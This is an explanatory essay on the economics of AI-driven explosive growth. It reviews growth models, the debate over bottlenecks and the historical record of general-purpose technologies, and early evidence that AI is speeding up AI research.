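If equipment improves by 3% a year and capital's share is 0.4, output grows by 2% a year, close to the American trend in output per person. Raising the share to 0.9 increases that growth to 27% a year. In a more detailed 2001 model, the economist Robin Hanson assumed that computers' productivity doubles every two years, and found that letting them replace all labour could raise growth from 4.3% to 45% a year.

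Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth could reach 30% with no technological progress at all. In their model, society saves part of its output and spends it on AI workers and other capital. The best split puts 70% into AI workers, and growth settles at approximately:

growth of output = 1,262 × saving rate ÷ (cost of an AI worker in dollars)^0.7

The number 1,262 comes from American data for 2019, when 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital produced about $20 trillion of output. The cost of an AI worker is based on an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. Chips with that much computing power cost about $15,000 in 2023. With a saving rate of 20%, which is ordinary for a Western country, output in the model grows by 30% a year.

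This result depends heavily on the inputs. If the brain performs ten times as many calculations as assumed, an AI worker costs $150,000 and growth falls to about 6%. But chip prices were halving roughly every two and a half years, and at that rate the cost would fall back to $15,000 in a little over eight years. Software could also be more efficient than the brain.

Depreciation is a bigger problem. Erdil and Besiroglu leave it out of the main calculation, yet their cost estimate assumes that a chip runs for three years. If all capital lost 30% of its value each year, a saving rate of 20% would only replace what wore out, and the economy would not grow. Reaching 30% growth would require a saving rate of 40%, which they note some East Asian countries have achieved. Delays of a few years between saving and finished equipment would also cut growth to around 60% of the calculated rate. The cost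 estimate excludes any rise in chip prices as demand soars. It also excludes robot bodies, although an industrial welding robot cost about $100,000.

Accumulation alone could therefore produce explosive growth, but only by a thin margin at 2023 prices. The general claim that cheap machine labour would greatly raise growth is better supported. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the literature, found that fully automating production alone, so that machines can make more machines, has a large effect on growth.

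Erdil and Besiroglu also make an argument they think is weaker, that AI could cause a one-off jump in output. Suppose AI can do unlimited work on 90% of tasks, people move to the other 10%, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, which makes the scarce tasks a serious bottleneck. Output would still rise a hundredfold. If that took ten years, growth would average 58% a year, and if it took twenty, 26%. But unlimited work is a generous assumption, since they estimated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers.

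After weighing these arguments against nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks, they judge explosive growth this century "about as likely as not" (a probability of 33% to 66% on their scale) if AI can do nearly all the work that people do. They consider any probability below 20% unreasonably low, but they also reject high confidence in explosive growth, because the prediction applies growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

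Their estimate is compatible with Davidson's "more than a third", which has a similar condition. They cite his 30% as though it also depended on advanced AI arriving, but he attached no such condition. They also give roughly even odds of both widespread automation and explosive growth this century. This claim is much stronger because it requires near-complete automation to be likely, and they leave the case for that to other works.

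### Models from 2025 and 2026

More recent models describe AI itself in greater detail. *GATE* (2025) is an interactive simulation of AI and the world economy from Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil and Besiroglu wrote their review. Investment pays for chips and for research into better chips and software. Together these determine "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for improvements in software. As effective compute grows, AI can take over more tasks and supply more digital workers for each one. Output rises, and the economy reinvests part of it.

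*GATE* is closer to the accumulation argument than to Davidson's loop of ideas, because research makes AI labour cheaper and more capable but does not improve technology in the rest of the economy. Leaving out that other progress tends to understate growth. The model makes rapid expansion costly, for chip factories and data centres as well as for other capital, and it allows for energy limits. Users can add a fixed input such as land. The basic version tends to overstate growth in one respect, because it has a single planner who foresees the whole course of automation and invests accordingly. Real investors are less certain, and Epoch AI expects uncertainty to slow investment, so it offers an optional setting that includes uncertainty. Users also choose how well AI substitutes for people and how much computing full automation requires. The growth path depends on those choices, so the model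 does not give one forecast.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, again focus on the loop of ideas. They model a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive, as when better chips speed up work on software. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth accelerates if these technological and economic feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns. They call any growth that keeps accelerating "explosive", whether or not it has reached 30% a year.

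Davidson and colleagues then ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. If AI does all software research and automates 5% of the other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. A singularity is a point at which growth becomes infinite, so the model must stop describing the real economy before then. They find that the result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

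Six years is far shorter than the minimal model's two centuries, probably in large part because AI improves much faster than the economy grows. In the minimal model, doubling the initial growth rate halves the time to a singularity. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates suggesting that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given result in image recognition every 9 to 16 months.

The software loop can also run by itself, with no new chips. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains the simplest version: better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. Acceleration is hardest to achieve in this case because the amount of hardware is fixed. The condition is the same as setting *b* to 1 in the minimal model, so λ ÷ (1−φ) must exceed 1. The estimate for the whole American economy is only 0.32,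 but returns may be much higher in software. According to Epoch AI, researchers usually judge whether the ratio exceeds 1 from past growth rates. It does if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the resources used to improve them. Epoch AI cautions that research may not speed up in proportion to the number of AI researchers working in parallel.

*Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, by the research group Forethought, gives rough odds of 50% that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress without the others, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. That order fits the minimal model, in which acceleration gets easier as investment can expand more of the inputs. But the odds are for progress in AI, which could accelerate for years before world output grew by 30% a year.

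Nobody has yet measured these feedbacks well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls for research to estimate the condition for self-sustaining acceleration with economic feedback included, and to measure the returns to research away from a steady growth path. Existing estimates such as the 0.32 come from a century in which research spending rose gradually, and they may not hold if AI multiplies the number of researchers within a few years.

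## Does the slow record of steam and electricity count against explosive growth?

The objection from history runs as follows:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology, like steam, electricity and ICT.
2. Those technologies added little to yearly growth, even at their best: about 0.4 percentage points for steam, 0.4 to 1 for electricity, depending on the estimate, and 1.5 for ICT.
3. The gains came after a delay, which lasted decades for steam and electricity.
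4. Therefore AI will probably add a point or two a year at most, and not soon.

Economists and historians often make this argument. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, cites Crafts's findings on steam and thinks history should make people wary of extreme predictions about AI. In *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, the economic historian Brad DeLong expects small, cumulative gains that arrive later than Silicon Valley promises. Crafts supplied much of the evidence but didn't share the conclusion, since he expected AI to produce gains sooner than steam or electricity had.

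Erdil and Besiroglu accept the argument for technologies in general. They would not expect explosive growth from fusion reactors, for example, even though the reactors would be valuable. They make an exception for AI that can do nearly all human work, and think it "very unlikely" that the historical record alone justifies ruling out explosive growth.

### Small weights

One reason for the exception is that growth accounts multiply an input's growth by its share of income. To add 30 percentage points to annual output growth, an input with the 2.2% share of stationary steam engines would have to grow by about 1,400% a year (30 ÷ 0.022). An input with labour's share, about 60%, would need to grow by only 50% a year.

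Steam's contribution was small largely because steam capital was a small part of the economy. Steam, electricity and computers were forms of capital that people worked alongside. None let investors expand the supply of labour, so their record is weak evidence about a technology that would.

However, AI would not start with labour's full weight in the growth accounts. If it did 1% of all work at the same pay as people, its income share would be 0.6%, and AI would have to grow by 5,000% a year to add 30 percentage points to growth. If it did half of all work, its share would be 30% and it would have to double every year. Even a technology on its way to replacing most labour would at first look like steam or ICT in the accounts, so both sides should expect AI's contribution to be small today.

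### Why cheap tasks lose weight

This reply assumes that AI's income share rises as it takes over more work. In a review of Davidson's report, the economist Benjamin Jones argued that the opposite tends to happen. Agriculture once made up about half of GDP but is now only a couple of percent, because food became so cheap as farming grew more productive. In 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. Computing has followed the same course. People increasingly spend their money on what the economy is still bad at producing.

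A small example shows how this works. Suppose half of all income goes to tasks that AI can do and half to tasks that only people can do, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5. Output, relative to today, is then:

output = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ *a* + 0.5 ÷ *h*)

Here *a* is the amount of work done on the AI tasks and *h* the amount done on the human tasks, both relative to today. If *h* stays at 1, increasing *a* has these effects:

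| Work on AI tasks | Output | Income share of AI tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (today) | 1.00 | 50% |
| 10 times | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 0% |

The first tenfold increase raises output by 82%, and the next one by only 9%. If the income share had stayed at 50%, a hundredfold increase would have raised output tenfold. So if AI remains unable to do some tasks, growth accounting with today's labour share exaggerates how much AI can raise output.

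How much it exaggerates depends on the elasticity, and this was a point of dispute between Jones and Davidson. Jones wrote that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson, using an elasticity of two thirds, replied that output would quadruple. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a formula that covers both cases:

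output gain = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here *s* is the automated tasks' initial share of income, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If *s* is one half, Jones's figure corresponds to a σ of about 0.37. A quadrupling would allow about five years of growth at 30% a year, while a 50% gain would allow less than two.

Both figures leave out what the displaced workers could produce elsewhere. If AI took over half of all tasks, those workers could move to the other half. In the simplest case, where the remaining tasks need only labour and anyone can do them, output would double again. Erdil and Besiroglu include this effect, which is larger when fewer tasks remain for people. The table shows the factor by which output would grow if AI did unlimited work on all the tasks it took over.

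| Tasks left to people | Elasticity 1/3, workers stay | Elasticity 1/3, workers move | Elasticity 2/3, workers stay | Elasticity 2/3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4 | 8 |
| 25% | 2 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 32 | 100 | 1,000 |

Because the outcomes range from a modest gain to a thousandfold one, much of the argument about bottlenecks is about these few numbers. Erdil and Besiroglu use estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States. That range is probably too favourable to their case. Firms automate more tasks when wages rise, so estimates for capital and labour can include the effects of automation as well as substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti point out that the elasticity between tasks differs from the one between capital and labour, and they use 0.3 for tasks.

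Assuming that displaced workers can move freely to any remaining task overstates the gain from AI, but assuming that they all stay idle understates it. Jones and Tonetti calculate that AI with infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by less than a fifth. If the displaced workers doubled the labour available for the remaining human tasks, the same kind of calculation gives a gain of nearly half.

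Their figure for software is also low. They calculate that infinite productivity in software would raise GDP by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, but they take software's share of GDP from the publishing industry. Bontadini and colleagues found that software capital earns about 7% of income in American business. With that share, the gain is 7.5%, which is still small.

### How weak links slow growth

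Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back output "weak links". In their model, firms hand a task to machines once machines can do it more cheaply. The switch itself adds nothing to productivity, because at that moment machines and people cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, because machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. They estimate that 87% of the growth in American TFP since 1950 would not have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after that year.

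In their projections, automation also speeds up research, which makes machines better and leads to more automation. The explosive-growth models have the same feedback, but this model adds weak links. Their projections use two rates of improvement.

If machines keep improving as they have in American business as a whole, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060 incomes are 13% higher than they would have been without any acceleration. Whether machines can eventually do everything makes almost no difference for 75 years. After that, growth explodes if AI can take over every task, but falls towards 0.5% a year if people must always do 3% of them.

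If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nearly reaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. This path starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the actual growth rate of American labour productivity in 2017–24. It is more useful for testing how long weak links can delay explosive growth than for predicting when it will happen.

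These results are the best quantitative case for slow acceleration, but they depend on a rough measure of past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one at different dates, a step they call "heroic". Their fast case also assumes the pace of automation in an industry where engineers had to develop machines for particular tasks. A single AI system that could learn most jobs might automate tasks faster.

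Neither author treats weak links as a permanent barrier. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate. The disagreement with Davidson is therefore mostly about how long machines would take to do the last tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu note that the last tasks matter most. If AI automates a constant number of tasks each year, growth is slow at first and very fast at the end, when the last weak links disappear.

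### Regulation, resources and resistance

Political resistance and slow adoption can be bottlenecks however well AI works. Benjamin Jones expects displaced doctors, lawyers and public employees to resist, and points out that most people live in countries that have not fully adopted even existing technology. Davidson agreed that politics could delay explosive growth considerably, but thought one permissive region would be enough to start it, because other regions would copy that region or fall far behind.

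That would still take time. A region that produced a tenth of world output would have to quadruple its own output in a year to add 30 percentage points to world growth. If it grew more slowly, it would first have to become a much larger part of the world economy.

Erdil and Besiroglu use the industrial revolution as evidence about regulation. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to keep its new technology at home by banning the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. Smugglers got workers, machines and blueprints out anyway, and the government eventually gave up. This shows how hard it is to stop a valuable technology from crossing borders. It is less relevant to a government that restricts AI within its own country, as governments did with nuclear power.

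Natural resources leave more room for growth than one might expect. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use, and that cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. But abundant sunlight does not determine how fast people can build solar panels. Their best precedent for rapid building is China, which sustained growth of around 10% a year and reached about 15% in its best years. Explosive growth would require the whole world to grow at twice that peak rate.

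They also consider whether AI might take over tasks too slowly for growth to be explosive. Even a ten-thousandfold rise in output would average only 12% a year if it took 80 years. They think full automation would take at most 30 to 40 years, because computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve. They rate regulation, scarce resources and slow automation as each "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth. But any one of them would be enough to prevent it, which is a good reason to put the overall odds of explosive growth at only about even, as they do.

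### Will the delay recur?

A delay reduces yearly growth only if it spreads the gain over a longer period, and it does not limit the eventual gain. If output quadruples in five years, growth averages 32% a year, whether those years begin in 2030 or 2070. If the same gain takes forty years, growth averages 3.5% a year.

Electricity shows that productivity growth can jump after a long delay. According to *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (1999), TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for more than 25 years, then by an average of 6% a year in 1919–29. This counts against DeLong's picture of small, steady gains. But manufacturing was only about 30% of the economy, so even this surge added less than 2 percentage points a year to national growth.

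Some causes of past delays apply to AI more than others. Computing power, unlike early steam power, has become cheaper quickly for as long as AI has depended on it. Bontadini and colleagues pointed out that firms need little new equipment to start using AI. Firms are also buying AI quickly. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

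Revenue measures what customers pay, not how much more they produce. It also can't keep growing this fast for long, since an industry that started at 0.1% of GDP and grew eightfold every year would equal half of today's GDP after three years. Still, steam was never adopted at anything like this speed.

Reorganisation is harder to speed up. Chad Syverson (2017) and his co-authors judged that the time needed to put AI to use was probably the main reason it had not yet raised measured productivity. Kishtainy likewise expects firms to need new ways of working before they get the full benefit of AI.

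The old delays seem most likely to return in physical work. Benjamin Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which would replace drivers but would not get passengers anywhere faster. Faster travel would require new kinds of vehicles and infrastructure, just as aeroplanes needed airports. Davidson replied that AI could raise output a great deal before anyone had to rebuild much. If everyone consumed what people with a million dollars a year consume now, world output per person would be about a hundred times higher. Jones objected that poor countries stay poor for reasons such as corruption and conflict, which AI does not obviously solve. His objection is strong, since most of those countries could already grow richer by using existing technology.

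### Faster AI research

The explosive-growth models also assume that AI can speed up research, and there is now some direct evidence of this. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data at Anthropic, a leading AI company, and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

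The size of the effect is uncertain. METR's estimates of the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and including models from other companies reduced the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic also removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

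This supports the assumption that AI can speed up AI research, which is central to the recent work of Davidson and colleagues. It is much weaker evidence about GDP, and even within AI research there are signs of weak links. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that doubling the pace of progress may have required AI to make researchers about ten times as productive. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power for training. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and new ideas get harder to find. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, considers the tenfold figure very uncertain.

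Outside AI companies, research often depends on things slower than computing. Benjamin Jones points out that if an AI system needed a bigger particle collider to test its theories, researchers would have to wait for one to be built. Firms then have to put the results of research to use, and the tasks that remain hard still limit output. The same limits applied to earlier advances in computing. Charles Jones notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet American growth has stayed near 2% a year.

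### Which precedent fits?

Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, treats AI as a general-purpose technology that would normally change the economy gradually. But he argues that if AI replaces human labour in most areas, the closest precedents are the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. Both were lasting changes in how economies grow.

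Crafts's figures show that steam never added much to British growth in any one year, yet Britain moved to permanently faster growth during the steam age. Measuring only steam would have missed most of that change. A small contribution from one technology is therefore compatible with a large change in the economy's long-run growth rate.

The Industrial Revolution is still an awkward precedent for explosive growth because the acceleration was slow. Even in the mid-nineteenth century, British output per worker grew by little more than 1% a year. Benjamin Jones also doubted Davidson's inference from one tenfold rise in world growth to another, because such ratios depend heavily on the starting growth rate, which nobody knows well. If growth was once 0.03% a year instead of 0.3%, the same reasoning would make 300% growth look possible. In his view, history has demonstrated an increase of about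 3 percentage points.

Davidson agreed that the ratio was sensitive, but replied that an economist in 1600 could have used Jones's argument to dismiss growth of 3% a year, and would have been wrong. This is a good reason not to reject 30% growth merely because it has never happened, but any reason to expect it has to come from the models and from what AI can do. Jones found a decade of 30% growth more plausible than a century of it, which would make people 250 billion times richer.
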